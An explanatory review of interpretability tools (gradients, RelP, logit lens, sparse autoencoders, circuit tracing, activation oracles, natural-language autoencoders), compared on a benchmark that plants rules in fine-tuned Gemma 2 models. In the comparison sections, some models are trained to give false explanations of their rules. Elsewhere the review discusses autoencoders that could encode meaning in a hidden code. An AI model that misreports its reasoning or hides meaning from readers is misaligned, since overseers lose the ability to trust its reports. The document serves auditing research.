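| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Across all eight models, RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The Gemma row is the most relevant to the planted rules, because Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the same size of Gemma 2. In its residual stream, RelP's estimates account for about 59% of the variation in the true effects, against 15% for attribution patching. The results for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, are much weaker, so RelP may not work as well on large models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out the attention rule in all these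 tests, so the correlations don't show whether it helps.

The test also differs from how Zhong and colleagues use RelP, since they have no second prompt to patch from. They run the modified backward pass on a single car description and add up the lengths of the resulting vectors for each field, as in gradient saliency. Several of RelP's rules are meant to make the scores add up to the model's output, but these scores don't, because lengths can't cancel one another. The correlations with activation patching suggest that the modified gradient will be less noisy, but only the prediction test can show whether the field scores are useful.

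### Flat regions and missing thresholds

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to one input, so it is zero wherever Δ is flat, even for a field that decides the answer.

Zhong and colleagues' fuel-economy model, with its threshold between 30 and 35 miles per gallon, is a good example. These are the RelP scores for five of its ten example cars:

| Miles per gallon | Answer | Score for fuel economy | Highest other score |
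|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | no | 29.6 | horsepower, 12.9 |
| 55 | no | 29.6 | horsepower, 11.1 |
| 35 | no | 43.1 | horsepower, 17.0 |
| 30 | yes | 2.5 | price, 6.5 |
| 25 | yes | 2.5 or less | price, 9.0 |

On the rejected cars, fuel economy scores far higher than any other field. On the accepted cars it scores lower than price, even though raising the fourth car's fuel economy from 30 to 40 would change the answer to "no". Fuel economy probably scores lower there because Δ is nearly flat around the accepted cars. Someone who looked at a single accepted car would therefore have picked the wrong field. Averaging over the ten cars solves the problem here, with fuel economy first at 20.7 and horsepower second at 9.8.

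Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, produced a more extreme case by setting the weights of 14 small networks by hand. Each network detects one chemical pattern in a molecule, so the atoms that matter are known exactly. Gradient saliency didn't rank the relevant atoms perfectly for any of the 14 when the networks had a final step that outputs 1 if the pattern is present and is flat around that value. Matuszek and colleagues stress that these networks show what can go wrong, not how often it does in trained networks.

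Even a correct ranking of fields leaves much of a rule unknown. In the fuel-economy model, the score was highest at 35, just above the threshold, but very low at 30, just below it, so it is a poor way to locate the threshold. Locating it is harder because the model receives numbers as digit tokens. Going from 30 to 31 replaces one token with another, and no small change to an embedding corresponds to a slightly higher number.

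A predictor has more to work out when a rule uses several fields. For the car model whose relevant fields were drivetrain, horsepower and colour, those three had the highest average RelP scores (14.2, 12.4 and 7.7 respectively), followed by year (6.3). GPT-5.1 still left horsepower out of its rule. The scores don't show how fields combine, so even a predictor that knows all three fields has to work out the tree's questions and outcomes.

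Some criticism of gradient scores matters less when the goal is to predict a model's output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes these methods for giving credit to variables with no statistical link to the quantity a model is meant to estimate. For example, a model might estimate people's weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from the reading on a scale. The clothes' weight may be unrelated to the person's weight, yet it gets a large score. That would mislead someone studying what determines body weight, but the score is correct for someone predicting the model's output, because changing the clothes' weight in the input changes the output.

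### Choosing a reference input

One response to flat regions is to look at the gradient in more than one place. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, draws a straight line from a reference input to the actual input and averages the gradient along it:

score of feature j = (input value − reference value) × average derivative along the line

Suppose a model accepts cars that get up to 32 miles per gallon (output 1) and rejects the rest (output 0), with a steep but smooth drop in between. For a car that gets 25, the gradient is zero. With a reference of 58, the line from 58 to 25 crosses the drop, the average derivative is −1/33, and the score is (25 − 58) × (−1/33) = 1. With a reference of 20, the line never reaches the drop and the score is 0. Both scores are correct, but they answer different questions. The first is about why the model accepted this car rather than one that gets 58,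 and the second is about why it accepted this car rather than one that gets 20.

Averaging helped a great deal in the hand-built chemical networks. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14, with the same final step that made gradient saliency fail. But Matuszek and colleagues also found molecules in which it scored a carbon atom above atoms in the pattern, although that carbon had no effect on the output at any point on the line. The carbon increased activity inside the network, which produced gradients at some partly faded versions of the molecule, and those gradients counted towards its score.

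What a reference of zero represents depends on how the data is encoded, so it may not be neutral. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) constructs two networks that have the same outputs and gradients but whose inputs differ by a constant. For example, one network might receive a car's year as 2016 and the other as 16, the number of years since 2000. If each extra year adds 0.1 to the output, the gradient is 0.1 in both. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives the year a score of 201.6 in the first network and 1.6 in the second.

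Reference values also affect tests that compare attribution methods. In the deletion test, a researcher replaces the features with the highest scores and measures how quickly the output falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that which method scores best depends on the replacement, even for a model that is a weighted sum. If the replacement is zero, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are optimal, because removing a feature takes away its weight times its value. If the replacement adds random noise, the plain gradient is optimal, because only the weight matters. The rankings also changed with the replacement when they compared more than fifteen methods on an image classifier.

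A car description has no obvious reference. An all-zero embedding isn't a word, and the fine-tuning data contained no cars without a brand. Another real car is a better choice, but then any field with the same value in both cars gets a score of zero. The original form of RelP would have the same problem if its second prompt described another car. Gradient saliency and Zhong and colleagues' version of RelP don't need a reference, but they miss a field's influence where small changes in the input barely change the output.

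### The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

Users of Integrated Gradients often cite two properties in its favour. It is complete, meaning the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the reference. It is also linear in the sense that, if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, another popular method, also has both properties and uses an average over many inputs as its reference.

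Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which later appeared in PNAS, prove that these properties don't make a method reliable for predicting what happens when a feature changes. The theorem concerns a user who wants to distinguish between two ways the model might behave as one feature varies within some distance of its present value. It has these conditions:

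- The method is complete and linear.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- The reference includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The models under consideration include simple functions made of straight pieces, with any behaviour inside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, any test based only on the feature's score satisfies

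sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

When a method is used to test whether a model's output responds to a feature, its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a response, taken for the worst case among models that do respond. Its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports no response, taken for the worst case among models that don't. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

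A model with a single feature shows why. Let the reference be 0 and the input be 10. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at 10 minus the output at 0. Suppose one model's output is 5 everywhere between 9 and 11, while another's climbs steeply from 2 to 8 over that range, passing through 5 at 10. If both outputs are 0 at the reference, both scores are 5, even though small changes in the feature around 10 affect only the second model's output. If the second model's output at the reference were 5 instead, its score would be 0 despite the steep climb. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because it covers models that depend on only one of them.

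The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the scores that Zhong and colleagues use. Gradient saliency isn't complete, because it has no reference and its scores are lengths, which can't add up to a negative difference. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does. The original RelP aims to be close to complete, but the version used on the planted rules adds up lengths and so loses that property. Half of the fields also have only two values, which violates the theorem's condition about continuous change.

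A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then checked whether attribution scores could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to a tenth of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no better on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables had learned simpler functions, for which a local slope is a better guide. The car rules are also small tables, written out as sentences, so they are a favourable case for gradients.

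Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. They prove that with enough runs this works for any model whose output can't change faster than a known rate. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect whether a model responds to small changes in a group of ten features, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. Fields with two values take far fewer runs to check, since flipping all five on one car, one at a time, takes five extra runs. Zhong and colleagues rule out extra runs by giving every predictor the same ten answers and no further queries. An auditor with ordinary black-box access can make more queries, and could often measure a field's effect directly instead of estimating it from a gradient.

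## Reading the activations

Gradient methods trace an answer backwards through the model. Most other interpretability methods turn activations into something a person can read. Zhong and colleagues publish the output of several of these methods for the same used BMW that they scored with RelP. The model accepts only used cars, so it answers "yes".

### Activations as words

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the last token's final vector is its vector at any earlier layer plus whatever the later layers add:

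logits = normalise(vector at layer L + all later additions) × unembedding matrix

The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

logit lens at layer L = normalise(vector at layer L) × unembedding matrix

The result is the set of logits the model would output if every later layer added nothing. For each of the 26 layers, Zhong and colleagues gave the predictor the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They also noted the layer at which the choice between "yes" and "no" settled. These are some of the top tokens for the used BMW:

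| Layer | Tokens and their logits |
|---|---|
| 0 | end-of-text marker (154.0), full stop (145.0), comma (131.0) |
| 3 | start-of-text marker (98.5), "The" (40.5), opening bracket (38.2) |
| 12 | "yes" (24.5), start-of-text marker (19.5), "Yes" (14.8) |
| 24 | "yes" (35.0), "YES" (18.1), "Yes" (16.8), "no" (16.4) |
| 25 | "yes" (20.9), "1" (16.2), hyphen (15.8) |

A user can learn from this that "yes" was ahead by about halfway through the model. But the predictor already has the answer "yes", because this car is one of its ten examples. None of these tokens names a field, either. Zhong and colleagues also tried a version that reports the logits of field names such as "brand" and "price" at each layer. Using these logits for prediction requires assuming that a field's name scores higher when the field matters to the answer, which the calculation doesn't guarantee.

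The early layers look like nonsense partly because what later layers add doesn't average to zero. If later layers lower the comma's score by 3 on every input, the lens overstates that score by 3 every time. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias by comparing the average probability the lens gives each token with the average the model gives it. For most layers of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits, which means the lens gave the tokens this model tends to output 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family was 0.0068 bits.

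Layers may also represent the same thing in different directions, and the unembedding matrix fits only the last of them. The tuned lens corrects for both problems by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens = logit lens applied to (A × vector + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to match the model's own final probabilities, and the corrected lens had much less bias. It also worked well on fine-tuned versions of a model, so a tuned lens made for the original Gemma 2 might work on the car models. It probably wouldn't help a predictor much, though, because a perfect lens of this kind would show the model's eventual answer at an earlier layer, and the predictor already has that answer.

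Another way to turn an activation into words is to find the tokens whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. Cosine similarity measures this:

cosine similarity = (activation · embedding) / (length of activation × length of embedding)

Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this comparison is close to the logit lens with the effect of the embeddings' lengths removed. Zhong and colleagues describe it in one place as covering the tokens of the input and in another as listing the 30 most similar tokens in the whole vocabulary. The difference matters to a user because a readout restricted to the input's tokens can only return words like "used" and "BMW" that the predictor can see in the car's description.

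### Sparse autoencoders

Many concepts don't correspond to a single token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its own list of concepts, called features, from a large collection of activations. Its encoder converts an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

feature strengths = threshold(encoder matrix × activation + constant)

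rebuilt activation = decoder matrix × feature strengths + constant

The threshold sets small values to zero. Training minimises

|activation − rebuilt activation|² + λ × sparsity penalty

The sparsity penalty grows with the number or strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of features, and no feature would have a specific meaning.

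The penalty also affects which concepts a user sees. Suppose activations had two numbers, and an autoencoder had learned features for "used" in the direction (1, 0), "BMW" in the direction (0, 1) and "used BMW" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as either 3 times "used" plus 4 times "BMW", or 5 times "used BMW". Training favours the second because it uses one feature instead of two. A user looking for the "used" feature would then find it inactive on a used BMW.

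Features come without names, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a short label for it. The label therefore describes the text that activates the feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. Zhong and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, with labels from the website Neuronpedia. Gemma Scope's features come from the original model's activations on general text, and the car rules came later.

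At around 20 features per layer, one car yields about 520 labelled features, and even that is a selection. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of choosing:

- Raw activation takes the strongest features at the last token.
- TF-IDF, a weighting borrowed from document search, multiplies a feature's average activation by the logarithm of its rarity, so that a feature active on almost any text ranks lower. A further version keeps only features whose labels contain words such as "brand" or "price", which cuts the 520 to about 137.
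- Gradient weighting ranks features by how much they push the logit difference towards "yes" or "no". The usual estimate is the feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to it.
- Mean difference compares the model's average activations on accepted and rejected cars, and weights the result by the gradient.

With TF-IDF and the keyword filter, the published readout for the used BMW includes these features:

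| Layer | Label | Activation | TF-IDF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | affirmative answers | 13.40 | 72.27 |
| 18 | describing condition | 5.99 | 40.63 |
| 18 | certain model year | 5.90 | 40.33 |
| 18 | car brands and models | 5.81 | 34.41 |
| 23 | references to specific car models and features | 25.12 | 172.08 |
| 23 | references to the BMW brand and its products | 14.94 | 101.22 |
| 23 | features related to automobile safety | 11.45 | 72.15 |

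The labels are readable and mostly correct, since the car does have a condition, a model year and a brand. Only condition affects the answer, but the features for all three have almost the same activation at layer 18, and at layer 23 a user would conclude that the brand matters most. The rarity weighting doesn't help here because, within each layer of the published extract, it ranks the features in the same order as their activations do.

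Gradient weighting takes account of each feature's effect on the answer, but the labels of the top features still don't give a predictor a usable rule about used cars. For the same car, the three features with the largest scores at layer 25 all push towards "no". The first two have labels about artistic or cultural expressions (−7.44) and legal or structured standards (−6.59), and the third has no label (−5.09). At layer 0, the top feature's label is about the structure of computer code (+0.89). None of these labels mentions cars. The fine-tuned model may use these features for something that their labels, written for general text, don't cover.

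### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't show how they affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for drawing those effects as a graph, from the input tokens to the output. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activation they were given. Transcoders can therefore replace the feed-forward layers, and their features become steps in the calculation.

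Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer model on prompts that the original model had completed correctly but without great confidence. The version with transcoders chose the same next token as the original half the time. To study a single prompt, they add back what the transcoders miss as error terms, and fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values on that prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and each feature's effect on later features can be calculated using only multiplication and addition.

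The graph has four types of node: active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits. An edge from one node to another has the weight

edge = activation of the source × connection weight from source to target

The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. If a "used" feature with activation 6 has a connection weight of 0.5 to a "say yes" feature, it contributes 3. A "BMW" feature with activation 5.8 and a connection weight of zero contributes nothing, however active it is. A graph could show a user how much each feature contributes to others, which the list of SAE features leaves out.

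Those edges are hard to find among all the others. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for this method, computes the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every other feature and output logit. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token, which for a sixty-token car description would make 6,000 features and some 18 million pairs. Not all pairs can interact, because a feature only affects later layers and the same or later tokens, but they found that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. They prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they explore through an interactive display.

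GPT-5.1 had to read the graphs as text. Each node came with its token position, feature number, label and activation, and each edge with its weight. If an edge takes ten tokens to write down, 20,000 edges take 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.1 needed graphs for ten cars. Zhong and colleagues therefore kept only features relevant to the fields and truncated the text to about 200,000 tokens, or around 20,000 per car, to fit GPT-5.1's context window (the most text it can take in at once). The cut may have removed edges that mattered, so a poor score in this test is stronger evidence against the shortened text than against the graphs. Zhong and colleagues list better ways of presenting circuits as future work.

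Even with unlimited space, the graphs would show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it, because the method holds attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt in which the model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect it mainly directs attention. The car models may have the same problem, since Zhong and colleagues' fine-tuning changed only attention weights, some of which determine which tokens the model attends to. If a model ignores the interior of new cars by not attending to it, the graph for a new car won't show that the car's condition was the reason. RelP's rule for attention has the same gap, but RelP still ranks condition first for the used BMW.

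### Activation oracles

Instead of reading lists and graphs, a user could put a question about the activations to another language model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several language models to answer such questions. The prompt to the oracle contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a review is positive. After an early layer, the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder receives an activation v from the target model, rescaled to the same length:

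new h = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

The rescaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers, whose lengths may differ greatly. It also discards any information that the length of v carried.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues took from the text that produced the activations. Some questions are about instructions given to the target model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the largest group, the oracle sees the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The training set has about a million examples, and training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on one high-end processor.

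This training rewards an oracle for giving the expected answer, which it can often do without learning anything about how the target model works. It can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and says that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle that works this way gives no new information to a predictor who already has the prompt. Text inversion doesn't explain all of the results, though, because Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' oracles sometimes recovered facts that fine-tuning had put into a model and that the prompt didn't mention.

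None of the three kinds of training question is about whether the output would change if part of the input did. An oracle will still answer when asked whether the price affected the decision. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer, so a user who asks about the price may get a fluent account of its importance that is based more on the question than on the activation.

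### Natural-language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes an activation without being given a question about it. The tool has two parts, each made from a copy of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If the description captures what was in the activation, the reconstruction should be close to the original.

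Untrained copies produce nonsense when given an activation as a token, so the verbaliser needs initial training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude had only the text, so at this stage the summaries are guesses about the activations.

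Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation and earns more for those with a smaller reconstruction error:

reward = −|activation − reconstructed activation|²

In practice the reward is a logarithmic version of this, with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser's writing readable. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. Success is measured as the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always giving the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. It rises from 0.3–0.4 after the training on summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end.

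This reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text cited a particular set of royal annals. Such a claim may not worsen the reconstruction, because it points to roughly the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. They advise users to look for themes, and to trust a specific claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

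Worse, the two parts could develop a code in which words don't have their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. That rules out a code based on exact wording, but not one in which talk of dogs consistently stands for baking recipes, since that would survive translation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this by starting some autoencoders for a 7-billion-parameter model on deliberately implausible descriptions. It counts a description as plausible if it fits the text, as "about dogs" fits a passage about greyhounds. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of these autoencoders' statements were still implausible, yet they reconstructed activations nearly as well as autoencoders with a normal start. So a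 good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a description means what it appears to mean, and the readable meaning comes largely from the summaries used at the start of training.

Zhong and colleagues didn't try either of these verbal tools on the planted rules. Natural-language autoencoders would have had the same length problem as the circuit graphs, because describing sixty tokens for each of ten cars, at 500 tokens per description, takes 300,000 tokens for a single layer.

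### Represented and used

Suppose two models that judge cars have identical weights up to layer 18 and differ only after it. One accepts used cars and the other accepts BMWs, so they give different answers about a new BMW. The brand can be read from the layer 18 activations of both models, but only the second model uses it. For any given car, these activations are the same in both models, so no readout computed from them alone can distinguish the models, whether it comes from a logit lens, a sparse autoencoder or a verbaliser. A gradient can distinguish them because the backward pass runs through the later layers, where they differ.

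Real activations may contain some hints about which fields a model uses. Fine-tuning changed the car models throughout, and a model that ignores colour may be less likely to carry the colour forward to its last token. But Gemma 2 had learned to represent brands, prices and years before it was fine-tuned on a rule about cars, and it still represents them when they are irrelevant. Zhong and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the used BMW's SAE features. The predictor can't distinguish a feature that is active because a field is present from one that is active because the field matters.

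Readouts written in sentences have the same problem. In their test with edited prompts, Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor make up to five calls to a tool. With sparse autoencoders, each call returned the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens, so the predictor could see as many as 2,400 labels before judging one claim. The tools' outputs nearly always included both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but lacked the connection between them. Among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to infer causes from weaker signs, such as a concept appearing near the tokens where the behaviour occurred.

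Changing an activation and running the model again directly tests whether the model uses what it represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to say "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a mouse or a house, so it was using the rhyme it had planned. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictors run such experiments, because a predictor that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment whose result it is meant to predict.

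## Comparing the methods on planted rules

Zhong and colleagues found that gradients helped a predictor more than activation readouts did, by a few percentage points. This is expected, because a gradient depends on how a model uses a field, while most activation readouts mainly reflect what the input contains. The table gives the percentage of unseen answers that each predictor got right, averaged over 240 models, with 90% confidence intervals.

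| Method | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 |
| Cosine similarity | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 73.5 ± 2.3 | 75.1 ± 2.3 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 |
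| Elicited explanation | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Tree vote | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 |
| Sample-only baseline | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |

RelP beat the sample-only baseline in all three setups, by 4.7, 6.4 and 3.7 points, and gradient saliency beat it by 2.9, 2.8 and 2.6. The paper's text gives a range of 2.9 to 4.7 points for the two methods across all three setups, but that range is correct only for the models with no explanation training. The text also places every other white-box tool within about a point of the baseline, but circuit tracing scored 1.7 points below it in the setup without explanations and 2.3 points below it in the one with faithful explanations. Both shortfalls could be chance, though a predictor may well do worse when it has to read 200,000 tokens of graph than when it has no graph.

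RelP's advantage depends on which black-box predictor it is compared with. When models explain themselves truthfully, asking them gives 81.8%, which is better than any white-box tool. When their explanations are false, the tree vote gets 78.5% from the ten answers alone, so RelP's 78.7% is no real improvement. Gradient saliency does worse than the tree vote in both of those setups and only 0.8 points better in the other. The tree vote is too strict as a practical baseline because it searches only rules of the right form, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance. But its scores show that someone who knew the form of the rule could match gradient saliency without looking inside the model.

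### Naming the right fields

The evidence for gradients is stronger when we look at which fields the written rules mention. Without explanations, RelP raises the predictor's field F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%, and gradient saliency raises it to 73.6%. The other white-box tools change it by between −1.4 and +1.6 points. With RelP, 89.6% of the fields the predictor names are relevant, up from 69.0%, and the predictor finds 74.2% of the relevant fields, up from 59.3%.

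Gradient saliency also beats the tree vote on this measure in all three setups, by 3 to 6 points. This suggests more strongly than the accuracy scores do that gradients contain information missing from the ten answers. The comparison is rough, though, because the tree vote doesn't write a rule, so Zhong and colleagues count it as naming a field if that field appears more often than average in the trees that fit the answers.

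False explanations don't seem to affect a predictor that uses RelP. It wrongly named fields from the false rule 5.7% of the time, close to the 5.1% expected by chance. In that setup its F1 was 75.6%, while the predictor that read the models' explanations scored 56.2%, worse than a predictor given no extra information.

### Rule depth and number of examples

RelP's advantage varies with the depth of the rule. These figures are for models with no explanation training:

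| Depth | Accuracy, sample-only → RelP | Uplift | Field F1, sample-only → RelP | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 → 96.6 | +2.2 | 92.5 → 98.6 | +6.1 |
| 2 | 83.9 → 90.4 | +6.5 | 75.5 → 90.2 | +14.7 |
| 3 | 64.5 → 70.9 | +6.4 | 44.5 → 67.9 | +23.4 |
| 4 | 57.2 → 60.8 | +3.6 | 34.0 → 56.7 | +22.7 |

There is little left to gain at depth 1 and much more at depth 4, where RelP helps a lot with naming fields but barely raises accuracy. Zhong and colleagues attribute the small rise in accuracy to the difficulty of finding exact thresholds. Another reason is that a tree of depth 4 has 16 endings and ten cars can reach at most ten of them, so at least six endings have no example. Even someone who knew all four fields would have to guess what happens at those endings.

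Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3, 5, 20 and 50 example answers. With three, RelP led the sample-only baseline by about 10 points, both for models with no explanation training and for those with false explanations. An irrelevant two-valued field matches three yes-or-no answers perfectly about one time in four, so several wrong rules usually fit and a hint about the right field helps a lot. The lead shrinks with more examples, although the ranking of the methods stays much the same. An uplift figure therefore means little without the number of examples, and RelP is less useful to someone who can easily collect fifty answers.

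### Subject, wording and training data

Gradient-based scores helped in all three scenarios. Without explanations, RelP's uplift was 6.2 points on cars, 3.4 on films and 4.6 on policy violations, while gradient saliency's was 2.3, 2.7 and 3.7. RelP led gradient saliency by 3.9 points on cars but by less than one point on each of the other two.

The wording of the training examples makes a bigger difference. In the main comparison, the models learned from varied sentences and met an unfamiliar format in the test. Zhong and colleagues also trained car models on a single fixed sentence, and others on a plain list of fields and values, and tested each group in the format it had learned. Averaged over the three explanation setups, the uplifts in accuracy are:

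| Training format | RelP | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Varied sentences | +5.8 | +3.0 |
| One fixed sentence | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| List of fields and values | +4.3 | +4.3 |

RelP and gradient saliency both beat the baseline in all nine combinations of format and setup, but RelP clearly beats gradient saliency only on the models that learned from varied sentences. The evidence that gradients help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that RelP is the best way to use them.

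The sparse autoencoders and transcoders came from the original Gemma 2, and narrow fine-tuning might have changed the model too much for them to work. To check this, Zhong and colleagues trained some car models on one part general text to four parts car examples. On rules of depth 1 to 3, RelP's uplift was 7.3 points without general text, 3.3 when the general text was instruction-following data and 8.6 when it was web text.

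The paper reports that mixing didn't help the other tools. This holds for sparse autoencoders, whose uplift stayed between −0.5 and +1.7 points. It is less clear for the logit lens, which scored 82.8% on the models with web text against a baseline of 78.4%, an uplift of 4.4 points. With only 60 models this may be noise, but it is larger than the near-zero result described in the paper's text.

### An automated search for a better method

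Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a better predictor. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours and cost about $600. The researchers sent it 22 messages, mostly to keep it running, and none proposed a technique that helped. When Claude Code proposed changing a car's fields and running the model on the result, they ruled this out because every method had to work from the same inputs.

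The search started from a predictor that combined elicited explanations with gradient saliency and scored 78.0%. These changes helped:

- Replacing gradient saliency with RelP added 0.8 points within five minutes.
- Comparing each field's values in accepted and rejected cars added 0.7.
- A program fitted single-field rules to the ten answers, using the fields with the highest RelP scores, and listed them for GPT-5.1. This was the first variant to beat plain RelP on the 40 models that the search used for development.
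- New instructions told GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example.
- The prompt for an explanation named the top-scoring field when one clearly stood out, as in "yes, because the price".
- The readout listed only the four highest-scoring fields for each car.

Claude Code discarded more than 45 other variants, including some that used sparse autoencoders, attention weights, the logit lens and probes (small classifiers trained on activations). After about ten hours, the researchers encouraged it to look for ground-breaking ideas. It spent four and a half hours on activation-based methods, all of which made the predictions worse.

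In the final tests, the best variant scored 82.7% on cars, compared with 80.7% for RelP. It scored 80.6% against RelP's 79.2% on films and policy violations, and 79.5% against 78.7% on models with false explanations. These gains of one to two points are mostly within the error bars. Field F1 rose by 2 to 5 points.

Several of the useful changes had little to do with the model's internals. The list of fitted rules, for instance, partly duplicates the tree vote, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the final gain therefore probably comes from better reasoning about the ten answers. Measuring how much would require giving the sample-only predictor the same instructions and a list of fitted rules chosen without RelP.

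In a blog post, Zhong and colleagues take the small gain as mild evidence that real progress on the benchmark will require better methods, not just better prompts. This seems to overstate the evidence a little, because the improvement from RelP to the final variant was about as large as the improvement from gradient saliency to RelP, and much of it came from prompts and formatting. The search is also weak evidence that activations contain nothing useful, since one agent did it in one day.

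### Separate intervals and paired differences

Without explanations, gradient saliency scores 77.9 ± 2.2 in the main table and the baseline scores 75.0 ± 2.3. The intervals overlap, but this is weaker evidence against gradient saliency's advantage than it seems. The intervals measure how much scores vary from model to model, and much of that variation comes from some rules being far easier than others, whatever the tool.

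A paired comparison removes this variation by subtracting the two scores for each model before averaging. Suppose the baseline scores 95, 75 and 55 on three models, and a tool scores 97, 79 and 58. Each set of scores has a standard deviation of about 20 points, which makes an average lead of 3 look like nothing. The differences are 2, 4 and 3, with a standard deviation of only 1. The interval for a paired comparison is

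average difference ± t × (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of models)

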